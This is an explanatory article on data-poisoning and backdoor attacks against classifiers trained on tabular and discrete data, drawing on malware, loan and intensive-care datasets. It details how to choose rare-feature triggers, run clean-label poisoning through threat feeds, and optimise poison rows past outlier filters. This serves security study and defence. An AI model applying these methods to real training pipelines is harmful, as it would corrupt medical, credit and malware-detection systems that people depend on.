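# Poisoning attacks on classifiers trained on discrete and tabular data

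## What is training-set manipulation, and what do discrete and tabular data look like?

Training-set manipulation, which researchers usually call data poisoning, is an attack in which someone changes or adds to the examples a machine-learning model learns from, so that the trained model errs in a way the attacker wants. The targets are mostly classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes, such as harmless and malicious software, or patients likely and unlikely to survive. A training procedure derives a classifier's rules from many past cases whose classes people already know, so anyone who can change some of those cases or add new ones may be able to change the rules.

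Tabular data are arranged in a table, with one row per program, patient or borrower, and columns of different kinds, such as categories, yes/no flags, counts and measurements. Much of the data that companies and hospitals hold is tabular. An image, by contrast, is a grid of pixels that are all of one kind. A column is discrete if it can hold only separate values with nothing in between, such as categories or counts, but not body temperatures.

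### A classifier and its table

A lender's records, invented for illustration, might look like this:

| Applicant | Housing | Missed a payment before | Open loans | Monthly income | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rents | no | 1 | 2,400 | repaid |
| B | owns | no | 2 | 3,900 | repaid |
| C | rents | yes | 4 | 1,800 | defaulted |
| D | with family | yes | 0 | 1,500 | defaulted |
| E | owns | no | 3 | 3,100 | repaid |
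| F | with family | no | 5 | 2,050 | defaulted |

Housing is a category, missed payment is a yes/no flag, open loans is a count, and income is a measurement. These four columns are the features. The last column is the label, which the lender wants to predict for new applicants.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) set out the usual notation in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. The training set contains N pairs (x, y), where x is a row of features and y is its label. A model f maps any row x to a predicted label f(x), and training adjusts the model's parameters to make its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The parameters depend on the model. A linear model has one weight per feature; it multiplies each value by its weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the row, such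 as whether an applicant has more than three open loans. Gradient boosting, a popular method for tabular data, adds together the outputs of many small trees. A neural network passes the row through several layers of weighted sums.

Suppose the lender trains on applicants A to D and holds back E and F as a test set. The rule "a missed payment means default" fits all four training rows, but it gets E right and F wrong, so its test accuracy is 50%. That figure estimates how well the rule will work on new applicants. When the data include dates, researchers often split by time. For *EMBER*, a paper presenting a public dataset of Windows programs, Anderson and Roth (2018) kept the files from November and December 2017 for testing and trained on earlier ones. Even with a careful split, a test set measures errors only on the kinds of rows it contains, and some kinds of poisoning depend on this limitation.

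Most models need numbers, and "rents" is not a number. Coding the three kinds of housing as 1, 2 and 3 would run, but a linear model would then treat living with family as three times renting. One-hot encoding avoids this by giving each category its own 0/1 column:

| Applicant | Rents | Owns | With family | Missed payment | Open loans | Monthly income | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
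| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2,400 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3,900 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1,800 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1,500 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3,100 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2,050 | 1 |

Exactly one of the three housing columns holds a 1 in every row. Four features have become six columns.

### What attackers are after

In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) sort poisoning attacks by their aim. An availability attack lowers the model's overall accuracy until the model is unusable; researchers tried this early on against spam filters and worm-signature generators. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one chosen case, such as a particular person's loan application. A backdoor attack trains the model to respond to a trigger pattern and to behave normally when the pattern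 is absent.

In a table, a trigger is a set of features with specific values. Suppose an attacker adds a batch of rows to the lender's training data in which the applicant lives with family, has exactly seven open loans, and repaid. Few genuine applicants have both values, so little in the training data contradicts these rows, and the model learns that the combination means a safe loan. It then tends to approve any applicant with those two values, whatever the rest of the row contains. If F is the model the lender would have trained on untouched data and F_b is the one with the backdoor, the attacker wants F_b(x) = F(x) for every row x without the trigger, and F_b(x) = the attacker's class for every row with it. The lender's test set contains no rows with the trigger, so the test accuracy looks normal.

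Backdoor poisoning began in image recognition in 2017, when Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published *BadNets* and Chen and colleagues studied backdoors in face-recognition systems. One of the triggers Chen's group used was a pair of reading glasses, meant to make the system identify the wearer as someone the attacker had chosen.

An evasion attack alters only the test input and leaves the training data and the model alone, though from outside its effect can look the same as that of poisoning. For example, an applicant who works out the model's decision boundary and closes two loans the day before applying is evading the model. Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) compare evasion with backdoor attacks in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*. Evasion requires repeated calculation for each input, and sometimes complete access to the victim's model.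 A backdoor attack moves the work to the training stage. After that, the attacker only has to apply the trigger, which even a medical device with little computing power could do.

### Labels, rates and scores

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker changes labels as well as features. In a simple version on the lender's table, the attacker takes applicant C, who defaulted, writes in the trigger values and relabels the row "repaid". Joe and colleagues similarly add the trigger to the records of patients outside the target class, then change those patients' labels to the target class. In a clean-label attack, every altered row keeps its correct label, so the attacker would have to add the trigger to the rows of applicants who did repay.

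Clean-label poisoning is harder because a model can learn to classify correctly labeled rows without using the trigger. Attackers sometimes have to use it anyway because they don't control the labels. Severi and colleagues point out that security companies collect files through shared threat feeds, and antivirus engines assign the labels. Their attacker therefore plants the trigger in harmless programs, lets the engines correctly label them as harmless, and later puts the same trigger into malware.

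The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered or added. If the attacker alters 100 rows out of 10,000, the rate is 1%. When the attacker adds rows, the rate depends on whether the denominator is the original training set or the enlarged one. Adding 2,000 rows to 10,000 clean ones gives a rate of 20% of the original set but 16.7% of the set the model trains on. The difference is negligible at rates near 1%.

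Researchers measure a backdoor's success by adding its trigger to test inputs. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025), a paper on backdoors in tables with categorical columns, defines the attack success rate as the fraction of these inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class. If the attacker's class is "repaid" and the model gives that label to 180 of 200 triggered applications, the rate is 90%. But if three quarters of the applications already belonged to that class, a trigger with no effect would still score about 75% on an accurate model. Joe and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only on patients whose true label differs from the one the attacker wants. Severi and colleagues report the complement of the success rate, which is the model's accuracy on triggered malware that a clean model had recognised, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

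Clean accuracy is the poisoned model's accuracy on unaltered test inputs, and it means little without the accuracy of a model trained on untouched data for comparison. It can also make a bad model look good when one class is rare. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, built a benchmark of intensive-care stays in which 13.23% of the patients died. A program that predicted survival for everybody would be about 87% accurate on it. Studies that predict deaths most often report the AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor; guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Harutyunyan and colleagues report both the AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the share of flagged patients who died with the share of deaths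 that the model flagged and can be more informative when one class is rare. In malware detection, the equivalent worry is false positives, which are harmless programs that the model flags. They cost security companies money, and a sudden rise in them would reveal the poisoning.

### What the attacker knows

Severi and colleagues distinguish four things an attacker may know (the feature list, the training data, the type of model and its parameters) and two an attacker may control (the features and the labels). Their least restricted attacker can set any feature to any value that already occurs in the harmless training files. A weaker attacker has only part of the training data. Another has no access to the victim's model and must train a surrogate, a substitute model that uses the same features, in the hope that an attack that works on the surrogate also works on the victim's model. A further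 restriction limits the attacker to features that can be changed without breaking the program. All of these attackers know the feature list, an assumption that Severi and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation.

Papers use "black box" for attackers with quite different levels of knowledge. In Tajalli and colleagues, the attacker does not know the victim's type of model but has the entire training set. In Severi and colleagues, the attacker can send inputs to the model and read the outputs. Chen and colleagues assume the least knowledge, with an attacker who knows neither the model nor any training data beyond the examples the attacker supplies.

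An attacker with access to the victim's model or a surrogate can find out which features its predictions depend on. The usual tool is the SHAP value (from SHapley Additive exPlanations), which measures how far one feature pushed one prediction towards or away from a class. For example, a model might predict the risk of default from two features, whether the applicant has missed a payment and how many open loans they have. If its average prediction over all applicants is 20%, and it predicts 70% for an applicant with a missed payment and five loans, the SHAP values divide the extra 50 percentage points between the two features.

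Suppose the model would on average predict 50% with only the missed payment filled in, and 30% with only the five loans. If we reveal the missed payment first, it adds 30 points and the loans then add 20. If we reveal the loans first, they add 10 points and the missed payment then adds 40. Averaging over the two orders gives the missed payment a SHAP value of 35 and the loans 15, which add up to the full 50 points. The order matters because the features interact. Five loans raise the prediction more for someone who has also missed a payment.

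With more features, the same calculation runs over every possible subset. Seventeen features have 131,072 subsets, so practical software uses shortcuts or estimates. In the malware work of Severi and colleagues, a positive SHAP value means the feature pushed the prediction towards "malicious", and a negative one means it pushed towards "harmless". The values are in log-odds, not percentage points. Each value applies to a single prediction, and the same feature can push one program towards "malicious" and another towards "harmless". SHAP values describe only the model, so a large value does not show that the feature causes anything in the world.

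### The datasets

The experiments reuse a few public datasets. One of them, EMBER, closely resembles the lender's table except in scale. An example record in Anderson and Roth describes a Windows file of 33,334 bytes that imports 41 functions (a count), has no debugging section (a flag), belongs to the command-line subsystem (a category) and has a code section with an entropy of 6.37 (a measurement of how random its bytes look). Programs can import functions from an open-ended list, so one-hot encoding the function names would need a column for every name in existence. EMBER's code instead hashes each name, using a fixed formula to assign it to one of 1,024 columns, so unrelated names can share a column.

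EMBER has several releases that are easy to confuse. The security company Elastic, which maintained the dataset until it archived the project in April 2026, describes a first release of 1.1 million files from 2017 or before and a second of 1 million from 2018 or before, with the 2018 files chosen to be harder to classify. Severi and colleagues used a version of the first release with 2,351 features. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) still uses the 2018 release, which has 400,000 malicious, 400,000 harmless and 200,000 unlabelled files. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) present a successor, *EMBER2024*, that adds Android, Linux and PDF files, though about 89% of it is still Windows software. They label a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flag it, and harmless if none flags it in a scan at least 30 days after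 the file first appeared.

The EMBER releases all contain numbers computed from files, but not the files themselves. Researchers use "feature space" for the vectors a model receives and "problem space" for the files or records those vectors represent. Changing a number in the feature space is trivial, but producing a working program that yields that number may not be.

Drebin, a collection of Android apps, is an extreme example of discrete data. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, list every permission, hardware component, network address and suspicious function call that appears in any app, about 545,000 items in eight groups. They give each app a 1 for every item it contains and a 0 for the rest. An app that sends premium text messages has a 1 for the permission to send SMS and probably a 0 for the permission to delete packages. Nearly all of its other entries are also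 0. The collection is old. *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* (2023) applied the same extraction to newer apps and obtained about three million features, only 600,000 of which occurred in more than one app.

The health data come mostly from MIMIC-III. In *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) released the records of 38,597 adults treated in intensive care at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. (Its successor, MIMIC-IV, covers about 364,627 people, according to *M3*, a paper on querying clinical data through language models.) Poisoning experiments tend to use the benchmark that Harutyunyan and colleagues built from MIMIC-III, where the task is to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours in intensive care. Each stay is a grid of 17 variables by 48 hours. About 57% of the values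 are missing, as Joe and colleagues note, because staff don't measure some variables, such as weight, every hour. The benchmark fills each gap with the last recorded value, or with a preset normal value if there is no earlier record. It also attaches a missingness mask, a table of 0s and 1s that shows which values were measured and which were filled in.

One-hot encoding widens this grid. In *Transfer Learning for Clinical Time Series Analysis using Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the 17 variables become 59 columns, and the mask adds 17 more, for 76 in all. Twelve of the variables are continuous, so the five categorical ones take up 47 columns.

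| Dataset | Size | Features | Task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER 2018 | 1 million Windows programs | 2,381: flags, counts, measurements, hashed names | Malicious or harmless | Elastic; Joyce and colleagues |
| EMBER2024 | 3,238,315 files in six formats | 2,568, of the same kinds | Malicious or harmless; also malware family, behaviour and others | Joyce and colleagues |
| Drebin | 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious Android apps | About 545,000, all yes/no | Malicious or harmless | Arp and colleagues; Severi and colleagues |
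| Contagio | 10,000 PDFs, half of them malicious | 135 numbers on structure and metadata | Malicious or harmless | Severi and colleagues |
| MIMIC-III benchmark | 21,139 intensive-care stays | 12 continuous and 5 categorical variables, hourly | Death in hospital | Harutyunyan and colleagues; Joe and colleagues |
| Adult Census Income | 32,561 people | 5 numerical, 7 categorical | Income above $50,000 a year | Tajalli and colleagues |
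| Bank Marketing | 11,162 clients | 6 numerical, 9 categorical | Whether the client takes out a term deposit | Tajalli and colleagues |
| Forest Cover Type | Over 580,000 patches of land | 10 numerical, 44 yes/no | Which of seven types of forest cover | Tajalli and colleagues |

The last three are general-purpose benchmarks with no particular link to security. The sizes for Adult and Bank Marketing describe the preprocessed copies that Tajalli and colleagues used, and other papers use versions with more rows or columns. Forest Cover Type is less discrete than its 44 yes/no columns suggest, because they encode only two categories in one-hot form, with 4 columns for wilderness area and 40 for soil type. A genuine row therefore has exactly two 1s among them.

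## What changes when features are categories or bits instead of pixels?

An attacker can brighten a pixel from 120 to 123 without anyone noticing. In the lender's housing column, an applicant rents, owns or lives with family, and no value is only slightly different from "rents". The attacker can only replace a category or leave it alone, so the size of a perturbation to such data depends mostly on how many features the attacker changes.

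### Measuring a change

Most research on distances in tables concerns evasion, but the same measures apply to triggers. For images, the usual choice is an Lp norm, according to *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019). If an attack changes column i by δᵢ, the L1 norm adds up the absolute changes |δᵢ|, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the L∞ norm is the largest single change. The L0 distance, which for flags is the same as the Hamming distance, counts the columns that changed. Suppose one attacker shifts 1,000 pixel values by a single level each, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and another flips four yes/no flags:

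| Measure | 1,000 pixel values, one level each | Four flags |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1,000 | 4 |
| L1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| L2 | 0.12 | 2 |
| L∞ | 0.004 | 1 |

The image attack is far larger than the flag attack by L0 but far smaller by L2 and L∞. For flags, L0 is the number flipped, L1 equals L0, L2 is the square root of L0, and L∞ is 1 if any flag changes, so the other norms add no information to L0.

Tables that mix categories with numbers are harder to handle. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, point out that switching a one-hot category produces a large, fixed L2 distance, while numerical columns allow much smaller ones. If applicant A moves from renting to owning, two housing columns flip and the L2 distance is √2, about 1.41. If A's income rises from 2,400 to 2,640, and the lender has rescaled incomes so that the lowest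 in the table is 0 and the highest is 1, the distance is only 0.1. An attack that minimises L2 will therefore tend to change income rather than housing. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) reports that four standard attacks on three mixed datasets altered mainly numerical columns and changed few or no categories. Counting how many original features change removes the imbalance, because housing and income each count as 1. But the count treats an income rise of 1 and a rise of 1,000 as equal, so *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of evasion attacks on tables, scores the number of changed features and the distance separately.

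Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that distance is often the wrong measure. Their example is a fraud detector that sees the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. A switch from an Android phone to an iPhone can be priced, but it is unclear whether it is "imperceptible". They replace distance with the cost c(x, x′), in money or effort, of turning row x into row x′. Unlike a norm, this cost can differ between a change and its reverse. It can also differ between categories of the same feature. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) sets the cost of changing the email address on a transaction at $0.12 for a Hotmail address and at infinity for addresses no longer available.

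Poisoning researchers mostly measure a change by counting the features it modifies, as Severi and colleagues do for a trigger's footprint. The attacker has to modify those features in every poisoned row and in every input meant to set off the backdoor.

### Other constraints on a trigger

One-hot columns constrain one another, so an attacker who switches on "owns" has to switch off "rents". A calculation that treats the columns as independent numbers can produce a row with two 1s, or with 0.3 in each column. Tajalli and colleagues note that a defender could easily spot a row with several active categories and delete it.

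Each column also has its own range. The "out-of-bounds" triggers in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) are set to a column's maximum plus a tenth of its range. In the lender's table this would give a plausible income of 4,140 but an implausible 5.5 open loans. Such values make strong triggers because no genuine row contains them, but anyone who sorts the column will find them at the top. Pixels all share one range and ordinary photographs can use the whole of it, so the values in a pure white patch can also appear in other photographs. Pleiter and colleagues also built triggers from each column's most common value. These were harder to spot and usually worked, but they needed poisoning rates of up to 3%.

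Columns have no spatial order, so shuffling the columns of the lender's table loses nothing, whereas shuffling the pixels of a photograph destroys the image. A trigger in a table therefore cannot be a patch or a pair of glasses, which a model recognises as a shape made of neighbouring pixels. Columns may still depend on one another. Severi and colleagues give the example of a program's section count, which rises whenever someone adds a writable section. A trigger that sets the total section count and the writable section count separately may describe a file that cannot exist.

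Finally, a single column may carry much of the signal. Pleiter and colleagues suggest that this is why enlarging a trigger helps less in tables than in images, where a single pixel carries little information. It also makes an attack's success harder to interpret, because changing an important column can alter even a clean model's prediction. In *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (2023), Tian, Qiu and colleagues inserted a four-feature trigger, chosen by one of Severi's methods, into malware that a clean neural network had recognised. The network then recognised only 44% of it, so more than half of the effect that an attacker might credit to the backdoor was evasion that required no poisoning.

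### Pixels are discrete too

Pixels in an ordinary digital image are discrete, with 256 brightness levels per colour, but the levels are ordered and each step is only 0.4% of the range. An attacker can therefore treat brightness as continuous and round at the end, with an error of at most half a level. Many columns in a table also have ordered, closely spaced values, including incomes and malware features that range from 0 to 65,535. Flags have only two values, so the smallest step covers the whole range, and categorical features such as housing type have no order at all.

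*Density Boosts Everything* (Tian, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier defences against evasion that made images more like binary flags by reducing their colour depth, in one case to a single bit per pixel. This leaves the attacker far fewer small changes to use.

Two examples help separate the effects of discreteness from those of tabular form. A black-and-white scan with one bit per pixel is discrete but not tabular, while a table of blood pressures, temperatures and weights has no flags or categories.

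| Constraint on the attacker | Black-and-white scan | Table of measurements |
|---|---|---|
| No small change to a value | Yes | No |
| One-hot columns must sum to 1 | No | No |
| Values outside the observed range stand out | No | Yes |
| No spatial order | No | Yes |
| One feature may carry much of the signal | Rarely | Yes |

Of these constraints, only the lack of small steps comes from discreteness alone. The one-hot rule applies when a table contains categories, and the last three constraints apply to any table, even one made entirely of measurements. Tajalli and colleagues observe that earlier backdoor attacks on tables, including those of Pleiter and colleagues, mostly altered numerical columns, so those experiments are weaker evidence about categories and flags than about tables in general.

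### Why a model learns a trigger

If nearly all the training rows in some region of the feature space have the same label, a model can reduce its training errors by predicting that label throughout the region. Severi and colleagues explain backdoors this way, saying that the poisoned rows create a dense area around the trigger and the model moves its decision boundary to accommodate them.

Poisoned examples that share a combination of features have more effect when few existing examples have that combination. In an invented example, a security company has 10,000 programs, of which 20 harmless and 20 malicious ones have both flag A and flag B. An attacker adds 100 correctly labelled harmless programs with both flags, so 120 of the 140 programs with both flags, or 86%, are now harmless. If 2,000 programs of each class had already had both flags, the same additions would have raised the harmless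 share from 50% to only 51%.

| | Both flags rare | Both flags common |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless and malicious programs with both flags | 20 and 20 | 2,000 and 2,000 |
| Harmless share after 100 additions | 120 of 140 (86%) | 2,100 of 4,100 (51%) |
| Additions needed to reach 86% | 100 | 10,000 |
| Growth of the group after 100 additions | 250% | 2.5% |

If n programs of each class have the combination and the attacker adds k harmless ones that also have it, the harmless share becomes (n + k)/(2n + k). To reach 86%, the attacker has to add about 5n programs. In the common case, this would double the size of the dataset.

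Using a rare combination of flags also protects the model's clean accuracy. If the model learns to label every program with both flags as harmless, it misclassifies at most 20 of the original 10,000 programs, or 0.2%. If the combination is common, the same rule would misclassify 2,000 programs, and training would push the model toward a more accurate rule.

The arithmetic leaves out every other column. A malicious program with both flags still has many features that point towards "malicious". The poisoned programs also have other features that may already make them look harmless, which is the usual obstacle to clean-label poisoning. Tian and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a classifier that has two features, x and y, and relies mainly on x. Poisoned points that resemble ordinary harmless ones on x have little effect, even when their values on y are rare. Points with common values on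 y also have little effect, because the model must still classify the many genuine points around them. The boundary moves most when the poisoned points look unusual for their class on x and have rare values on y.

Experiments on real malware data support the idea that rare triggers work better, and show that flags and counts behave differently. On EMBER, whose features are mostly numerical, poisoning 0.01% of the harmless training files (30 files) with a trigger of four rare values cut a neural network's accuracy on malware carrying the trigger from 100% to 0.22%. On a set of Android apps with yes/no features, poisoning about the same share (10 apps) with a four-flag trigger left the accuracy at 53%, and it took 32 flags to bring it down to 0.47%. A count that runs into the thousands has many values that almost no program takes, but a flag has only two settings, so an attacker restricted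 to flags has to combine several to make a rare trigger.

*Density Boosts Everything* comes closer to a direct test by making the data less sparse and repeating the attack. With 1% of the harmless class poisoned, the attack's success rate on EMBER was 99.99% against an ordinary neural network. Merging rare values with their neighbours and bundling sparse features together reduced it to 29%, and training on extra copies of the data with rare values filled in brought it down to 24%. Merging accounted for most of the drop, but it also leaves an attacker fewer values to choose from. The result is therefore consistent with the density explanation, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. The same paper finds that malware data is much sparser than seven ordinary tabular datasets, including Forest Cover Type, so attackers may find less empty space to exploit in a typical table of loans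 or census records.

A similar density result holds for continuous inputs. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) show that for a trigger of fixed size, the best direction is the one in which the density of clean data falls fastest. For bell-shaped data, this is the direction of least variance. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, prove a related result for a family of linear models and find the same pattern in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. A flag that is on in a share p of rows has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is a half and about 0.01 when p is 1%, so low variance in a single flag means that nearly every row has the same value.

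Wang and colleagues also show that if clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger in that direction can be arbitrarily small. One-hot columns contain such a direction because their sum is always 1. By this reasoning, a row with two 1s should make an excellent trigger. But because clean data never contain such a row, it is also the one a simple validity check would catch first.

The same is true of rare combinations. In the example above, the attacker raises the number of programs with both flags from 40 to 140, and a defender would see the jump only by knowing to count that pair. Drebin's 545,000 flags form about 149 billion pairs, and a trigger may use more than two flags. Checking one flag at a time may not help, because if A and B each appear in 2,000 programs, the poisoning raises each total by only 5%.

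The attacker can choose how rare the trigger is in genuine data. When Severi and colleagues chose each feature and value separately, no genuine program matched the trigger once it included three or four features. These triggers were effective but relatively easy to defend against. When they chose values that already occurred together in harmless Windows programs, hundreds or thousands of genuine programs matched, even with triggers of up to 32 features.

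### Faint changes spread over many features

An attacker can also stay hidden by making many changes to an image that are each too small to see. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose a linear model gives each one a weight of 0.1 or -0.1, and the attacker shifts every number by two levels out of 255 in the direction that favours the target class. Each shift moves the model's score by less than 0.001, but together they move it by 2.4. The picture looks the same, so a person who checks the label will still find it correct, which suits clean-label poisoning. This approach requires changes across much of the image. In *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2023) found that existing image triggers were either visible or not sparse.

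An attacker can't divide a change like this into smaller changes across yes/no flags. With the same weights, each flag moves the score by 0.1 or not at all, so the attacker needs 24 flips to get the same total. In the Android collection that Tian and colleagues used in 2023, the average app has 41 flags on. They limited their practical triggers to 16 additions, which brings an average app to 57 flags, and only about a quarter of apps have more. Adding 24 would bring it to 65. Using more flags in the trigger makes the app look stranger, whereas an attacker altering an image can make each change fainter by spreading a fixed total over more pixels.

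Clean-label attacks on tables can succeed, but they rely on rare values. Pleiter and colleagues put an out-of-range number in one numerical column of correctly labelled rows and reached success rates above 90% in most of their experiments. On the Forest Cover Type dataset, the attack on a neural network called TabNet needed 121 such rows, compared with 37 when the attacker could also change the labels. To make small changes to categories as well, Tajalli and colleagues recode each category as a number, but the attacker must convert the result back into a real category before anyone trains on it.

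## Can a poisoning attack be optimised over categories?

Attackers can optimise a poisoning attack over categories, but so far only approximately. Exact solvers work only on very small tables. In the most extensive experiment on backdoors in mixed tables, an optimised trigger worked better than a random one against neural networks but not against boosted trees.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

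Suppose an attacker may add a fixed number of rows to the lender's table and wants the trained model to do as badly as possible. The attacker's rows affect the model only through training, so one optimisation problem sits inside another. Let D be the clean training data, P the poisoned rows and T the rows on which the attacker wants errors. Let L(θ; S) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on a set of rows S, meaning a measure of how badly its predictions match the labels. The problem is then:

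Choose P to maximise L(θ̂; T),

where θ̂ is the θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P).

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) use this form in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They limit the number of rows in P and require each one to get past the victim's outlier filter. For a backdoor, T would hold rows that carry the trigger, labelled with the target class, and the attacker would minimise the loss on them.

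Nobody can solve such problems exactly in general. When the features are continuous, though, the attacker can improve the poison a little at a time by working out how the trained model would change if one value in one poisoned row changed slightly. For example, the model might be a single number θ that estimates the average income of borrowers who repaid. Applicants A, B and E repaid, with incomes of 2,400, 3,900 and 3,100, so θ̂ is 3,133. If the attacker adds a fourth such borrower with income x, θ̂ becomes (9,400 + x)/4. Each extra unit of income raises θ̂ by 0.25, so the attacker knows which way to change x and how much θ̂ will move.

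Most models have no such formula for θ̂, but calculus still gives its rate of change at the trained solution. For a poisoned row x, the gradient of the attacker's objective is, up to a constant factor,

−gᵀ H⁻¹ M.

Here g is the gradient of the loss on T with respect to the model's parameters, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and M describes how the gradient of the row's loss changes with x. In the income example, with a loss of ½(θ − x)² per row, H is 4 and M is −1, so −H⁻¹M gives the same 0.25.

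The attacker moves x a short way along this gradient, pushes it back into the permitted region if it has left, retrains the model and repeats. This finds a local optimum, and a different starting point may lead to a better one. The method is also slow, so Koh and colleagues left their largest dataset, with 89,527 columns, out of their gradient experiments. They also fixed the poisoned labels in advance, because a label is discrete and has no gradient.

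### Why the gradient fails on a one-hot column

An applicant who rents has the housing columns (1, 0, 0). Suppose a gradient step towards home ownership changes these to (0.6, 0.5, 0). No applicant can have these values, because they include fractions and add up to 1.1. Setting the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0 makes the values valid, but it also returns them to (1, 0, 0), which undoes the step.

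If the attacker repairs the row after every step, the row stays in its starting category unless a single step is large enough to make another column the largest. If the attacker waits until the end, the columns may drift to (0.4, 0.6, 0), which rounds to "owns", but the planted row then differs from the one the attacker optimised. A gradient is reliable only for small changes, and switching from renting to owning is a large one. The victim also retrains on the altered row, which may change the weights that made the switch seem useful.

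In attacks on linear regression, a group led by Şuvak tried treating categories as continuous and then projecting them back to 0s and 1s. According to *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025), this did not improve the attacks, so the group left the categories fixed and optimised only the numerical features.

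### Relaxing and rounding word counts

Rounding has worked better on text, where each column counts how often one word appears. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, and Koh and colleagues a year later attacked a spam filter trained on 4,137 Enron emails and a classifier of 25,000 IMDB film reviews. Both relaxed the problem by letting the counts take fractional values during optimisation, then rounded them at random. A count of 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, so its average stays 0.3.

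However, rounding changes the distances. Suppose the relaxed solution gives 100 different words a count of 0.1 each. Its squared length is 100 × 0.01 = 1. After rounding, about ten of the words have a count of 1 and the rest have 0, so the squared length is about 10. A defender who deletes rows far from the centre of their class may keep the fractional row but delete the rounded one. Steinhardt and colleagues allowed for this by keeping the relaxed rows well inside the filter's limit, which also ruled out some of the more damaging rows.

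Koh and colleagues instead limited the expected squared distance after rounding. For a single count x, the expected square of the rounded value is x(⌈x⌉ + ⌊x⌋) − ⌈x⌉⌊x⌋, where ⌈x⌉ and ⌊x⌋ are x rounded up and down. This equals x between 0 and 1 and is piecewise linear over the whole range, so a linear-programming solver can handle it. The solutions also tended to be close to whole numbers, so rounding changed them less.

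On the Enron data, this correction raised the spam filter's test error by a few percentage points when the attacker added up to 3% poison. The complete attack raised the error from 3% to more than 20%. A basic version with plain random rounding never got past 10%, but it also lacked two other improvements, so rounding explains only part of that gap. Rounding a count of 0.01 up to 1 for a word with a large weight also made the model fit that row badly, so a filter that removes badly fitted rows could delete it. That filter reduced the error the attack caused by a few more percentage points. These experiments compare one way of rounding with another but do not measure how much damage the fractional rows would have done, so it remains unknown how much requiring whole numbers weakens the attack.

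Rounding also makes a theorem from the same work less useful. For logistic regression and support vector machines (another kind of linear classifier), copies of just two distinct poisoned rows, one in each class, can produce any model that a larger and more varied set could. The theorem allows fractional numbers of copies and assumes that any point between two permitted rows is also permitted. Whole-number rows don't meet that condition, because the point halfway between 0 and 1 is 0.5. Random rounding turns what would have been identical copies into different rows, which filters that look for isolated rows can then catch. Koh and colleagues partly made up for this by including each rounded row two or three times.

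The text data was still vulnerable. Steinhardt and colleagues raised the error on the film reviews from 12% to 23% with 3% poison, even though the defender knew the true centre of each class. Under the same kind of defence, error on two image datasets never exceeded 4%, even with 30% poison. They attributed the difference to the huge number of columns and irrelevant words in the reviews, which gave the attacker more room to get poison past the filter. The requirement for whole numbers complicated the attacker's calculations, but the extra columns mattered more.

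Word counts are ordered, so a count of 0.3 lies between 0 and 1. Housing types have no order, so the attacker would have to treat the three relaxed columns as probabilities, keeping them non-negative with a sum of 1, and draw a category from them. If the values are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the draw picks the third category, "with family", one time in five, even if it is the least useful of the three.

### Integer programming

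An integer-programming solver can take the one-hot rule as a constraint. The attacker specifies that each housing column must be 0 or 1 and that the three must add up to 1. The solver then searches the combinations, discarding any group it proves contains nothing better than the best solution so far.

Steinhardt and colleagues used such a solver on the Enron emails. The film review dataset was too large for it to solve even approximately, so they used random rounding instead. They also calculated an upper bound on the damage any attack could do. Their attacks nearly reached this bound on the two image datasets but fell well short of it on the text datasets, partly because the bound ignored the whole-number constraint and partly because the attacks were only approximate solutions.

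Their solver solved an easier problem than the full two-level one, because at each step it searched for the most harmful row against a temporarily fixed model. If that model is linear and no outlier filter links the columns, categories add no difficulty. With 20 features of three categories each, there are about 3.5 billion possible rows, but the attacker can find the worst one by checking 60 weights and picking the most harmful category for each feature separately. The full problem is hard because the victim retrains, so the weights change in response to every choice.

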